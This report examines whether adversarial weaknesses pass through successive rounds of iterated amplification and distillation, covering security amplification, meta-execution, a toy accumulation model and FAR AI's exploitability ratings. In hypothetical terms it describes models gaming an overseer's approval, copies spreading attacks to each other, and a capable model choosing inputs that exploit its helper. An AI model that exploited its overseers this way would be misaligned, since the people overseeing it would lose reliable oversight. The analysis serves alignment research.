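# Inheritance of adversarial vulnerabilities by successive distilled models

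## The training loop and how a weakness could pass through it

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot do or judge without help. In each round, an overseer consults many copies of the current model to become more capable, and developers then train a new model to imitate this strengthened overseer. The overseer consults copies of the new model in the next round. If each round brings a small gain, the gains can compound until the models far outperform the person who started the process.

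Defects might also compound. Suppose an odd input reliably makes the current model misbehave. An overseer who relies on that model may make mistakes on the same input, and a new model that learns from the overseer may then misbehave on it too. Researchers disagree about how much this would happen and whether the loop could be designed to counteract it.

### One turn of the loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) and tested it on small algorithmic problems. A human expert receives a hard question and asks a copy of the model a smaller question that would help answer it. The expert reads the reply, asks another question, and writes a final answer after a fixed number of exchanges. The model then trains on pairs of original question and final answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced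 AI* (2020) uses the notation Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. In training, M repeatedly learns to imitate Amp(M).

The *overseer* is the person or model that directs copies of the current model and whose answers or ratings train the next one. *Amplification* lets the overseer consult many of these copies, which together with the overseer form a slower, stronger decision-maker. *Distillation* trains a new, faster model to reproduce the amplified overseer's behaviour or to earn its approval. A *generation* is one round of amplification followed by distillation.

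Christiano and colleagues give the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The overseer asks one copy of the model which design would be more useful, another which would cost more, and a third what risks each design carries. The copy working on cost can in turn ask further copies about construction, maintenance and disruption during building, while the copy working on usefulness asks about particular routes and likely passenger numbers. The overseer then weighs the replies, which takes value judgements as well as facts. This process can be wasteful as long as it produces a somewhat better verdict than one copy would have reached alone, because any improvement gives the next model something to learn.

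In distillation, the new model receives the original question without the subquestions and learns to produce the verdict directly. Christiano and colleagues point out that it may solve the problem in a totally different way from the overseer, using rules of thumb that treat the question as a whole. The two systems could therefore agree on every training question and still disagree on an unusual one.

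The process can start with a model that answers at random. The human has to ignore it at first, but the model learns the simple answers that the human can give alone. The human can then use those answers to handle slightly harder questions. In the 2018 experiments, this ran continuously rather than in separate rounds, and a hand-written program split the questions in place of a human. On five tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a network, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. The experiments measured accuracy on ordinary questions, so they show that the loop can train a model but not what it does with a malicious input.

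Researchers have since used loops of this kind with language models. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) had several models produce joint answers, trained each model on those answers, and then had the improved models collaborate again. The single models gained 8.0% on average and the groups 14.9%. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek pooled many runs of a proof-checking model to label new proofs, then trained the next checker on those labels. The last two iterations used no human labelling. AlphaZero, an earlier program for Go and chess, used a similar loop in which a search through possible moves served as the overseer.

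### Vulnerabilities, random failures and drift

A *vulnerability*, or weakness, is an input or kind of input that reliably makes a model misbehave and that an attacker or an optimiser could find. The optimiser can be the training process. When developers reward a model for the overseer's approval, training pushes the model towards whatever earns approval, including anything the overseer approves by mistake.

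DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, labels a proof "correct" if no run of its checker finds a genuine fault. A second model earns its reward by writing proofs that the checker scores highly. A type of flaw that every run missed would therefore enter the checker's training data marked as sound, and the reward would steer the proof-writing model towards it. The procedure leaves this failure possible, but nobody observed it, and Shao and colleagues found that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

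A *random failure* is an error that one copy makes by chance and that other copies given the same input usually avoid. Random failures add up when many copies work on one problem. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* gives the example of a model that misbehaves in 1% of its decisions, so that a process needing ten good decisions fails 9.6% of the time. A simple remedy is to have three copies make each decision independently and follow the majority, which cuts the failure rate per decision from 1% to about 0.03%. *Reliability amplification* means combining copies so that the group has fewer random failures than one copy.

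Voting does not fix a vulnerability and can make it worse. If each copy fails on an input 90% of the time, a majority of three copies fails on it about 97% of the time. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived the general rule for language models that train on the majority vote of their own answers. For a question with two possible answers, if a single answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, the majority of m independent answers is wrong with probability at most e^(−2mγ²). If a single answer is right with probability at most 1/2 − γ, the majority is wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²). As m grows, the first bound quickly approaches 0 and the second approaches 1 at the same rate. With 51 answers and γ = 0.2, the bounds are 1.7% and 98.3%.

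Agreement among the copies gives no warning either, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training then rewards answers that match the popular mistake, which makes the mistake more frequent and widens its majority in the next vote. Both works study ordinary hard questions, where nobody is trying to cause the error. A shared mistake becomes a vulnerability once someone, or some training process, can steer the models towards it.

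*Gradual drift* is different again, because no particular input sets it off. One of the worries in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's proposals that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account, concerns a chain of delegation: a well-meaning assistant passes oversight to another, who passes it on, and a hundred layers down the last one works from a badly distorted version of the original wishes. Competence can drift too. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAIL*, ran a loop in which a model trains on its own behaviour when given extra information, and then becomes the teacher for the next cycle. On unfamiliar household tasks in a simulated environment, one existing method succeeded 66.7% of the time after the first cycle, 61.7% after the second and 41.4% after the third. Nobody attacked these models. They simply got worse across the board, which an ordinary test can pick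 up. (With the changes that Jin and colleagues propose, the same method rose to 78.4% by the third cycle.)

A model with an excellent average score can still have a vulnerability, which may go unnoticed until somebody looks for it. The FAQ gives the example of a weirdly compelling argument that causes a whole group of well-behaved agents to "go insane". Drift and random failure matter to inheritance mainly when they create or worsen a vulnerability of this sort.

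### Inherited and introduced weaknesses

Suppose the model in the transit example accepts any cost estimate, however absurd, when the words "independently audited" appear next to it. A dishonest contractor puts those words into one of the two proposals, and the copy that works on cost reports a very low figure. The overseer, who reads only the report, picks the wrong design, and that decision goes into the training data. If this happens often enough, the next model learns to favour proposals that contain the phrase. This is an *inherited vulnerability*, which the model has because the system it learned to copy had it.

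Several things could stop the weakness from passing to the new model. The copy looking for risks might detect that the figure is far below that of any comparable project. The overseer might split the question so finely that no copy received both the phrase and the price. Or the phrase might never occur in the training questions, and it is unclear whether the new model would then acquire the weakness.

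Suppose that the overseer judges every proposal well, but the good proposals in the training data happen to be long. The new model may learn to approve long proposals. Anyone could then get a bad proposal approved by padding it, which would not have worked on the overseer. This is an *introduced vulnerability*, one that the training process creates and that the copied system did not have.

Inherited weaknesses and those created by training call for different remedies. A wiser overseer removes faults that the next model would have inherited but does little about the ones that training creates. Copying the overseer more faithfully should reduce the differences between overseer and model that allow new weaknesses to arise, but it also passes on more of the overseer's faults.

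### A simple count

A toy calculation, devised for this report with invented numbers, illustrates how these processes combine.

Let the current model have W weaknesses. A share s of them still works on the amplified overseer. Amplification may also add some, a in number, that no single copy had. The FAQ has an example of how a group can go wrong where its members do not: asked to increase YouTube's revenue, some agents settle on increasing views, and others, who do not know what the views are for, count each view three times. Distillation copies a share c of the overseer's weaknesses into the new model, and training introduces n more. The next model then has

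c(sW + a) + n

weaknesses. (Those counted under a belong to the amplified overseer, so the next model inherits them.) The product cs is the share of the old weaknesses that gets all the way through. When it is below 1, the count settles at the value that reproduces itself, which is (ca + n)/(1 − cs).

Take a = 0 and n = 2, and start from a model with ten weaknesses:

| Generations completed | s = 0.95, c = 0.95 | s = 0.3, c = 0.9 | s = 1, c = 1 |
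|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 12 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 2.9 | 16 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 2.7 | 30 |
| Long run | 20.5 | 2.7 | no limit |

In the first case, each step stops one weakness in twenty, and the count still doubles before it levels off. In the second, amplification stops seven in ten, and the count drops to about 2.7 within a few generations. In the last, no weaknesses are removed, so the count rises by two every generation. The starting count doesn't affect the level at which the first two cases settle.

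The share of inherited weaknesses also differs. In the first case, 18.5 of the 20.5 weaknesses are inherited and 2 are new, while in the second only 0.7 of the 2.7 are inherited. When amplification filters well, most remaining weaknesses come from the latest round of training, and even a perfect filter (s = 0) would leave the 2 new ones.

The count gives every weakness equal weight, although one may take an afternoon to find and another may take years. A loop that removed only the obscure ones would lower the count without making the model much safer. The count also doesn't reflect that an attacker needs only one weakness. If a given effort has a 10% chance of finding any particular weakness, independently of the others, it has about an 88% chance of finding at least one when there are 20.5 weaknesses and about a 25% chance when there are 2.7.

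The rates may also change over time. As Christiano and colleagues describe training, the human does nearly all the work at first, later mostly coordinates the copies, and might eventually delegate even the choice of subquestions. That could raise s, because less of the reasoning would happen outside the copies. But s could also fall if more capable copies get better at catching each other's mistakes.

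Even so, the formula is enough to show how the three main views of the loop differ. The first view is that weaknesses accumulate, with s and c both close to 1, so nearly everything that a and n add stays in the line of models. The second is that amplification can filter weaknesses out, which is the aim of what Christiano calls security amplification. On this view, some way of combining the copies brings s well below 1 while keeping a close to zero. The third is that copying keeps adding new weaknesses, so n stays above zero in every generation and the count cannot fall below n, however small s becomes. The second and third views can both hold, as in the middle column of the table, but the first and second conflict because they assume different values of s.

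## The case that weaknesses are inherited and accumulate

A model that imitates a person well will fall for whatever fools the person. When an overseer consults many copies of that model, a harmful input has many chances to mislead one. The misled copy misleads others, the mistake reaches the overseer's final answer, and the next model learns from that answer. The new model then faces harder questions than those used to check the old one, and some of them expose faults that nobody has seen before. If all of this holds, each generation keeps nearly all the weaknesses of the last and adds a few more.

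Christiano, who proposed the method, takes this possibility seriously. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a public thread, he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the approach was doomed and listed some obstacles that might make it fail. Amplification might magnify kinds of error that are hard to control. Security amplification, which means combining copies so that a harmful input is harder to find for the group than for one copy, might also be impossible. Some of the sharper arguments for accumulation came from the replies.

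### From a person to the first model

Christiano's case for security amplification starts from inheritance. People behave surprisingly badly on some inputs, because of trickery, threats or even a bug in the software that shows them the question. Christiano reasons that an input with this effect on a person would have the same effect on a competent imitator.

Christiano's argument depends on the imitator being competent. A crude imitator might escape some of the person's weaknesses, since flattery can't work on a model that never learned to respond to it. A better imitator learns more of the person's habits, including the bad ones, so progress in distillation would make inheritance worse. Christiano also assumes that the imitation stays accurate on rare inputs as well as common ones, which is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

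Training on approval causes problems in a different way, because the model can learn to exploit an overseer's weakness without sharing it. Suppose a person approves any report with enough charts. Training then rewards the model for adding charts, whether or not charts would sway the model itself, and the next overseer who consults it receives reports full of charts. Christiano expects strong optimisation for a person's approval to concentrate on the cases where that person's judgement is unreasonable. This assumes only that training searches widely enough to find them.

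### More copies, more exposure

In CeSIA's example, each call fails 1% of the time, so an overseer that needs ten good calls fails 9.6% of the time. If a new model is trained on this overseer and the next overseer makes ten calls to that model, the result depends on a hundred of the original calls and fails 63% of the time. After a third round, it depends on a thousand calls and is right only about four times in 100,000. In general, if each call fails with probability p, a result that needs N good calls fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

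The formula assumes that failures are independent, so it does not prove that the loop will break down. That assumption fits random failures but not vulnerabilities, because if the words "independently audited" fool one copy, they fool every copy that reads them.

If 1% of transit proposals contain those words and every copy working on a proposal sees them, the overseer fails on that 1% whether it consults ten copies or a thousand. This constant average failure rate is little reassurance, because a contractor who knows the phrase can make the overseer fail every time, even if it consults only one copy.

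Extra copies matter when they read different things. A larger group breaks a problem into more subquestions, each of which could expose a copy to a harmful input. If, for illustration, one subquestion in ten thousand is harmful, the chance of encountering at least one is 0.1% with ten subquestions and 9.5% with a thousand. The system has the same number of weaknesses, but they are triggered more often. This can corrupt the next model only if a single misled copy can change the final answer.

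Random failures and weaknesses also affect training differently. When a new model trains on an overseer's approval and the overseer errs at random 1% of the time, the errors barely change the average reward, so the model still learns to avoid seriously bad actions. But if the overseer errs every time on a particular input, the reward for that input is always wrong, and more training data will not average the error out.

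### How one misled copy could mislead the rest

A misled copy can spread its mistake to the overseer through its replies and to further copies through its questions. Suppose the contractor's proposal contains a persuasive but bogus argument that ordinary accounting rules don't apply to transit. The copy working on cost accepts it, repeats it in its questions to the copies working on construction and maintenance, and includes it in its report to the overseer. The other copies are the same model, so they will probably find the argument persuasive too.

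Until a copy goes wrong, harmful inputs turn up by accident or because an outsider planted them. Afterwards, that copy chooses what the others read, and material chosen to change their outlook is more likely to do so than material they come across at random. Keeping messages short would help, since it is hard to overturn an outlook in 280 characters. But to get another turn, the misled copy only has to prompt a follow-up question with its first message.

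How far a mistake spreads depends on how readily each recipient accepts it. If a misled copy sits five levels below the overseer and each level passes a bad reply upwards 90% of the time, the reply reaches the top 59% of the time. If each level passes it on half the time, that falls to 3%. An attack that relies on exact wording may also break as soon as one copy paraphrases it, so the patterns that spread furthest are probably more ordinary. Gloomy text that leads its readers to write gloomily would last better, because each reader restores whatever the previous one lost.

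In the *Prize for probable problems* thread, a commenter named eric_langlois won $3,000 for arguing that a system of copies that each read only a small part of the input could be open to attack even if no single copy were. Langlois pointed out that such a system can in principle be Turing complete, meaning that it can run any program if the input describes one. Computer systems often acquire this property by accident. Attackers exploit it in ordinary software through return-oriented programming, chaining together fragments of existing code instead of adding their own. In the same way, an input might lead well-behaved copies through a series of reasonable-looking steps that together carry out the attacker's program.

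Langlois accepted that not every system of this kind would be Turing complete, but suspected that any version useful for general questions would be. William Saunders, another researcher, added that copies who each see very little may also be worse at noticing such an attack. In the simple count of weaknesses, these attacks count towards a, the weaknesses that amplification adds. They would worsen accumulation, but only if the next model learned the behaviour they produce.

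### FAR AI's assessment

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, weighed the danger that weaknesses will spread against a reason for optimism. Their starting point was that, as far as they knew, no machine learning system for a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. They put the chance of solving this problem before transformative AI arrives at 20%, of solving it only afterwards at 45%, and of never solving it at 35%.

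Their analysis divides each alignment proposal into a main system, which developers want to deploy, and a helper system, which they use to train or check it. A proposal is in trouble if the main system can exploit the helper and has an incentive to. In the imitative version of iterated amplification, the helper is the first imitation-trained model, which the researchers presume to be safe, and the main system is what the loop builds out of it. They gave these subjective ratings:

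| Proposal | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Risk of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned model of human preferences | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Plain imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated amplification | High | Low | Medium |
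| Tools that only audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Iterated amplification is rated highest for ability because the helper consults copies of itself and may know its own weak points. The FAR AI researchers warn that an adversarial response in any part of the tree of questions could "infect" the rest and make training unstable. They add in a footnote that a helper that knows its weak points may still be unable to exploit them, since recognising an attack may be easier than inventing one.

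The helper benefits from good answers, so it has little incentive to ask its copies questions likely to make them fail, and reason to avoid doing so. A system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, gains by finding its judge's mistakes. One consideration raises the risk and the other lowers it, and the researchers rated it as medium.

This reason for optimism has limits. The helper can steer away only from questions it recognises as dangerous, and it cannot control what an outsider puts in the original input. The rating also applies to training by imitation. If the next model instead learns by earning the overseer's approval, it is closer to the first two rows of the table, where training rewards exploiting the helper. So the essay supports the claim that a weakness could spread through the group, which is weaker than the claim that weaknesses steadily accumulate. In some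 versions of the loop, the system's own incentives work against that spread.

### Harder questions for later generations

Each round is meant to produce a model that can answer questions the previous one couldn't, so later models work on inputs that nobody used to test their predecessors. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* makes the general point that rewarding a model for acceptable behaviour during training assures us about its average behaviour, and only as long as the inputs it meets in use resemble the ones it trained on.

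One participant in the prize thread worked out how this could affect a long line of models, each of which must decide whether to answer a question or pass it down to its predecessor. A model that passes down too much leaves more work for the humans at the bottom, while an overconfident one gives a bad answer that may become training data. If generation i makes the overconfident mistake with probability pᵢ, the chance that no generation makes it is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). In an endless line, this product stays above zero only if the sum of log(1 − pᵢ) converges.

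The total risk stays low only if the mistakes become rarer fast enough. If every generation has a 1% chance of the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 63% after a hundred generations and keeps rising towards 100%. If the first has a 1% chance and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total never exceeds 2%. The commenter saw little reason to expect such an improvement. Questions from a very capable model would be bizarre inputs for an early one, and a capable model with bad aims could choose questions that exploit the early model's weaknesses. Developers can't train the early model for those questions in advance because they don't yet know what later models will produce.

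Christiano replied that the loop works somewhat differently, because a model that meets a hard question breaks it into simpler pieces instead of handing the whole question to a weaker ancestor. With enough steps, security amplification is supposed to turn an unfamiliar question into familiar ones. Christiano still agreed with the central point that developers would need a guarantee about inputs they cannot sample, and called the problem "clearly pretty hard", though easier than alignment as a whole.

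Christiano also argued that only some mistakes have to be prevented. A model may guess wrongly about what people want as long as it treats the guess as provisional and does nothing irreversible. He hoped that a smarter overseer could recognise the worse failures and that a model could learn never to make them, but conceded that this "might well be the diciest part of the scheme". The reply weakens the calculation, since many of the mistakes counted there would be harmless. But it doesn't show that combining familiar pieces always produces a safe answer, or that the model will recognise which questions it needs to break up.

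Another commenter described an attack that exploits the gap between early tests and later use. The attacker feeds the first model inputs that make it better at its current task but slightly distort its picture of the world. The distortion causes no problems for many generations and affects behaviour only once the system is far more capable. The commenter's example is personal assistants that "start a communist revolution".

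The attack depends on the distortion surviving every round in between. If s and c, the chances of surviving amplification and distillation in each round, are both 0.95, the distortion has a 36% chance of lasting ten generations. With s = 0.3 and c = 0.9, the chance is about two in a million. These figures treat the distortion as an ordinary weakness, but the commenter made it useful to the model, so training might preserve it.

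### Hidden errors and hostile environments

One critic argues that the method would fail even if security amplification worked perfectly. The critic grants that security amplification removes every weakness that came from the human overseer, that voting removes random errors, and that other techniques prevent catastrophic behaviour on unusual inputs. Even then, the critic argues, the method can't produce a corrigible model, one that keeps trying to do what its operators want and lets them correct it.

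Errors begin in distillation, because the new model is trained on the overseer's actions without access to the memories behind them. If an overseer rejects a plan because of a disaster they once witnessed, the model can only link the rejection to something in the plan. It therefore learns to imitate corrigible behaviour, slightly inaccurately, without learning the concept of corrigibility. Thousands of copies then repeat the small error in different forms. Voting doesn't remove it, since voting can catch only the errors that other copies recognise, and it keeps each generation close to the already distorted behaviour of the last. The critic compares the result to a random walk that takes thousands of tiny steps per generation. The critic adds that experts would need years to supply enough training data, and that a model's rules of thumb go out of date as the world changes.

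Most of this argument concerns gradual drift, and the critic's generous assumptions rule out much of what would count as a vulnerability. If other techniques do prevent catastrophic behaviour on unusual inputs, an attacker has little to exploit. The lost memories are the main part of the argument that applies to exploitable inputs. A model that wrongly ties the overseer's decision to some visible feature of a plan can go wrong whenever somebody adds or removes that feature. The training process creates this weakness, but later generations could inherit it.

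Another critic accused Christiano of assuming that developers can keep hostile pressure out of the system entirely. The critic noted that even ordinary people who act on someone else's behalf often have reasons to serve themselves. Christiano answered that removing such pressure is the goal, and asked where the critic had seen a stronger claim. The plan is to start with weak agents that aren't pursuing harmful aims, combine them without introducing such aims, and repeat.

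Christiano named several ways this could fail. The people in the system might deliberately use powerful optimisation to stay competitive and then fail to keep it aligned with what they want. Ideas that spread well might displace true ones. Or a person might, by chance or in some unusual situation, begin scheming towards a harmful end. Christiano believes there are plausible ways to deal with each. The critic found those answers too vague to count as solutions, and the exchange ended there. Even complete success would remove only the pressure that arises inside the loop, and the dishonest contractor is outside it.

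### What accumulation requires

Weaknesses accumulate only if both amplification and distillation pass on nearly all of them. If each step removes one weakness in twenty, a new weakness persists for about ten generations on average, counting the one in which it first appears. If amplification removes seven in ten and distillation removes none, the average falls to 1.4 generations. The average is the same if the two are reversed, so either step can prevent a large build-up on its own if it removes most weaknesses.

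Greater exposure and harder questions are reasons to expect that the overseer will encounter more harmful inputs and that tests will miss some of them, but they don't settle whether such a filter exists. Showing that weaknesses accumulate requires evidence that inputs that fool an overseer's helpers usually fool the overseer too, and that inputs that fool the overseer usually fool the new model.

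## The case that amplification can filter weaknesses out

Christiano set out the goal of security amplification in 2016. He hopes to arrange the copies of a model so that an input that fools one of them usually fails against the group. In the simple count of weaknesses, this would lower s, the share of weaknesses that still work on the amplified overseer. The models need not become more capable. The first model inherits a person's weaknesses, a group of its copies has fewer of them, and the next model learns from that group. Each further round repeats the process, which Christiano describes as "winnowing away" the person's quirks.

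A secure model would be useful in itself, but Christiano also wanted to use one to judge the results of large automated searches. Such searches tend to find results that the model wrongly approves. If these mistakes were hard enough to find, developers could run the searches with much less risk.

### Security as the difficulty of an attack

Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input on which a model fails to do even roughly what people want, rather than by how often it misbehaves on random inputs. A model with a low failure rate may still have a fatal phrase that a contractor can guess. Even thousands of weaknesses may leave a model safe in practice if finding any of them would take longer than anyone has.

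The task is to turn a model A into a group A⁺ that is significantly harder to attack. A⁺ can be much slower than A, perhaps taking a day to answer instead of a second, because distillation then produces a fast model that imitates the group. One attack may need a lot of computing and another a rare insight, so difficulty has no single scale. Christiano requires only that it rise on some sensible measure, whereas he requires amplification to improve ability in every direction.

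Each round must multiply the difficulty of an attack, because developers can run only a limited number of rounds. Suppose an attack on the first model takes an hour. After twenty rounds, an attack would take 21 hours if each round added an hour, but 2²⁰ hours, or about 120 years, if each round doubled the time.

The process also has to start out fairly secure. If ordinary inputs often made a copy fail, splitting a question would only create more chances for failure. Christiano thinks people are secure enough to begin with, since other people can't reliably exploit them.

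### How meta-execution works

Christiano's proposed method is meta-execution, in which copies of the model each handle small parts of a question and none reads the whole question. The copies exchange messages made of text and pointers. A pointer refers to content by a label, so a copy can pass the pointer on, or ask another copy about the content, without reading the content itself.

The first copy sees something like "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?", where [red] and [blue] are pointers. It can open a pointer to see the next layer, create another copy, send a copy a message and read the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked. The number of layers is unlimited, so one pointer can represent a whole book.

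The group also gives long answers in pieces. A program that needs a sentence asks the group for the first character, then for the rest, and so on. Each character is identified by a number, which the program works out through yes-or-no questions, such as whether the number is zero or whether it is odd. If a reply is neither yes nor no, the program can ask again.

The group starts with a fixed budget, perhaps a billion operations. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one operation, and a copy that asks a question must send part of its own budget with it. A copy that runs out must reply immediately. Messages can't be changed once written, so a misled copy can send a false reply but can't alter the messages other copies already have.

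In the transit example, the top copy would see only a request to compare [proposal A] with [proposal B]. Other copies would find the cost section, then the table, then the total. The copy that judges whether the total is plausible might see that figure, the length of the line and the number of stations. It would not see the words "independently audited", because it would have no reason to open the text that contains them.

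Each copy therefore reads material that depends partly on the attacker's input and partly on how other copies have processed it. Those copies try to pass on only material that a copy can handle safely. The attacker has to get something harmful through all this processing, which Christiano hopes multiplies the difficulty of an attack.

### A phrase that breaks any copy that reads it

Christiano's main example is a model that fails whenever its input contains the phrase "not playing solitaire". In a harder version, the model fails as soon as it thinks of the phrase. Showing it the letters one at a time doesn't help, because after "not playing so" it might predict the ending and fail.

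Nobody in the group knows about this flaw. A sufficiently capable group might discover it and learn to avoid the phrase, but Christiano doesn't count that as a solution. He wants a method that works for modest models in a reasonable time and holds up against attackers who are smarter than the defenders and may know of flaws the defenders don't.

Under meta-execution, the first copy receives the sentence as "the string with list of characters [x]", where [x] is a pointer to the letters. Copies divide the string into words, and the message becomes "the sentence with list of words [x]". For each word, a separate copy sees only that word and answers questions about it. Other copies then work out the grammar and build up a meaning in layers. The top layer is an assertion that somebody has property [y]. [y] points to the statement that they lack property [z], [z] points to the idea of currently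 doing [w], and [w] leads to a card game for one player. The group understands the sentence, although no copy has read or imagined the three words together. It would treat any other sentence the same way, so it doesn't need to know which phrase is dangerous.

The phrase could still turn up later, because the copies write many messages as they work. An attacker might ask a question whose most natural answer is "not playing solitaire". Christiano proposes that the copies choose their words partly at random. If a copy picks each of three words from ten equally good alternatives, any particular combination has a one in a thousand chance of appearing. The attacker can no longer just say the phrase and must create a situation in which the copies are likely to say it despite this randomness.

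Some copies will still encounter the phrase by chance, but reliability amplification can reduce these random failures. Randomness offers no protection when the phrase is as common as "one more", because the group can hardly avoid it. Christiano would say that a model that fails on such a common phrase wasn't secure enough to start with.

Parsing every message word by word would be very slow, so Christiano spreads the work over generations. One round splits a thousand-word message into sentences and gives whole sentences to the copies. Another splits sentences into words to make them safer to handle.

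Christiano admits that he can't argue convincingly that the method would work even in this example, and claims only that it is plausible. The example also favours the method, because the harm lies in an exact string of words, which paraphrasing destroys. But if the model trusts anything an auditor is supposed to have checked, the group could break up the phrase "independently audited", reconstruct its meaning correctly and still be fooled by that meaning.

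### Arguments that stay convincing at every level

A bad argument that persuades people is an attack of this second type. The group eventually has to judge the argument, and changing how it handles individual words won't help. Christiano proposes that the group judge the argument in the abstract. One copy checks whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], while other copies handle what the letters stand for. The group then reviews the record of its own reasoning and checks whether those steps should have persuaded it.

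If the group still accepts a bad argument, one possible cause is that someone asked whether a step followed and wrongly got a confident yes, because the step contained something misleadingly persuasive. A further round of amplification can split that step into parts and check them, just as a paragraph splits into sentences and a sentence into words.

The other possibility is that the sequence of steps is misleading. An attacker might construct an argument that convinces the group and remains convincing when the group reviews how it was convinced, and when it reviews that review. Christiano calls this a *fixed point*. No number of rounds could make the system harder to attack than it is to find such an argument. If finding one takes a thousand hours, a system that initially takes one hour to attack, and twice as long after each round, would stop improving after about ten rounds.

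Christiano finds it hard to construct a plausible example of an unreasonable argument that survives every review. He also wonders whether such an argument would be unreasonable at all, since people normally take surviving review as a sign of a good argument. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers are copies of the model that made the first judgement. If the model wrongly treats audited figures as needing no checking, a copy that reviews the decision will probably make the same mistake. Christiano doesn't claim to have settled the matter, and he thinks it much more likely that arguments can't be evaluated abstractly at all, so somebody will have to read them directly.

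Some judgements may also depend on an intuition that a person reaches within twenty seconds and cannot explain, and an attacker could make the decision depend on one such intuition. Christiano's example is someone who panics over a thought experiment about simulations and torture. The group could ask the question again with the details changed at random, compare reactions to similar cases, look for reasons why the intuition might be unreliable, and treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among several. These checks would expose an intuition that fails only on a particular wording, but most of them would miss one that is wrong across the whole range of cases.

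### Why splitting might make questions safer

Christiano later put the argument in more general terms, using a measure of how complex a question is. Imagine a well-meaning person who picks questions at random by many different strategies. Sometimes they type random letters, sometimes they ask about an event in their life, and sometimes they divide up the space of possible questions and flip coins to choose a region. Let µ(Q) be the probability that this process produces question Q. The complexity of Q is

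k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit makes a question half as likely. A question that comes up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits. Attackers don't draw questions at random, so for them k measures how much deliberate selection went into the question.

Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single copy, and k⁰ the level below which questions are too simple to split. Christiano hopes that kᴬ is greater than k⁰, so that all the unsplittable questions are safe. If every question above k⁰ splits into strictly simpler ones, a question at kᴬ splits into pieces below kᴬ, which are safe by definition. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on one copy.

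Building a group out of groups repeats the gain. If every subquestion is at least one bit simpler than the question it came from, each round raises the threshold by at least one bit. A one-bit rise doubles the number of random questions someone would expect to draw before finding an attack, which is the multiplication Christiano asked for. Twenty rounds would multiply that number by about a million.

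The argument depends on subquestions being simpler, and Christiano gives a condition for this. Half of the time, the imaginary person draws a question and then picks one of the N subquestions that arise in answering it. If Q′ is one of the subquestions of Q, the chance of reaching it through Q is µ(Q)/(2N). Adding up all the parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on that lead to Q′ gives

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …)/(2N).

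Q′ is simpler than Q when µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this if Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the parents. With sixteen subquestions, this threshold is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so somebody who sees only the subquestion must have less than one chance in 32 of guessing which question it came from. Each subquestion must therefore leave out about five bits of information about the original.

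Christiano's example is the subquestion "when did [a] happen?", which could come from asking whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If a thousand equally likely questions lead to this subquestion, it is at least log₂(1000/32), or about 5 bits, simpler than any of them. If only eight do, the same formula allows it to be up to two bits more complex than the question it came from. When a subquestion repeats most of an unusual question, few other questions could lead to it, so this argument doesn't show that it is safer to read.

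The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the person might also arrive at a simple subquestion by other strategies. Christiano treated the measure as provisional, writing that "there's no way that this is the right definition to use" and inviting others to improve it. The argument also depends on a separate and disputed claim that a group behaves well whenever each of its members does.

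### An overseer that sees very little

To use this argument, developers need to know how complex a question can be before attacks appear. Christiano thought that about 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) would probably contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt "pretty unsafe" about 10³⁰ (about 100 bits) and didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

Testers could check the lower figure directly. Christiano estimated that one person writing a question every 30 seconds in a normal working week would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people about 2 million. Ten people would therefore need fifty years to produce 10⁸ questions. But he expected testers who deliberately looked for attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which would cut the time to between about 18 days and five years. Random testing could not check the upper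 figure, because a machine that checked a trillion questions a second would need about 32 billion years to get through 10³⁰.

William Saunders worked out that this implies a *low-bandwidth overseer*, which may read only inputs from a finite set small enough to check for attacks. The limit applies to the original question and to replies from other copies, and the overseer sees only a pointer to anything larger. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a set of 10⁸ messages could hold every two-word message, and a set of 10³⁰ could hold every seven-word message but not every eight-word one. Real sentences are more predictable than random words, so a set of either size could cover somewhat longer sentences.

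A low-bandwidth overseer receives inputs from a finite set, so developers could record a person's response to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. Saunders offers this as a test of what the method can do, since anyone who doubts that consulting a fixed table many times could accomplish a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

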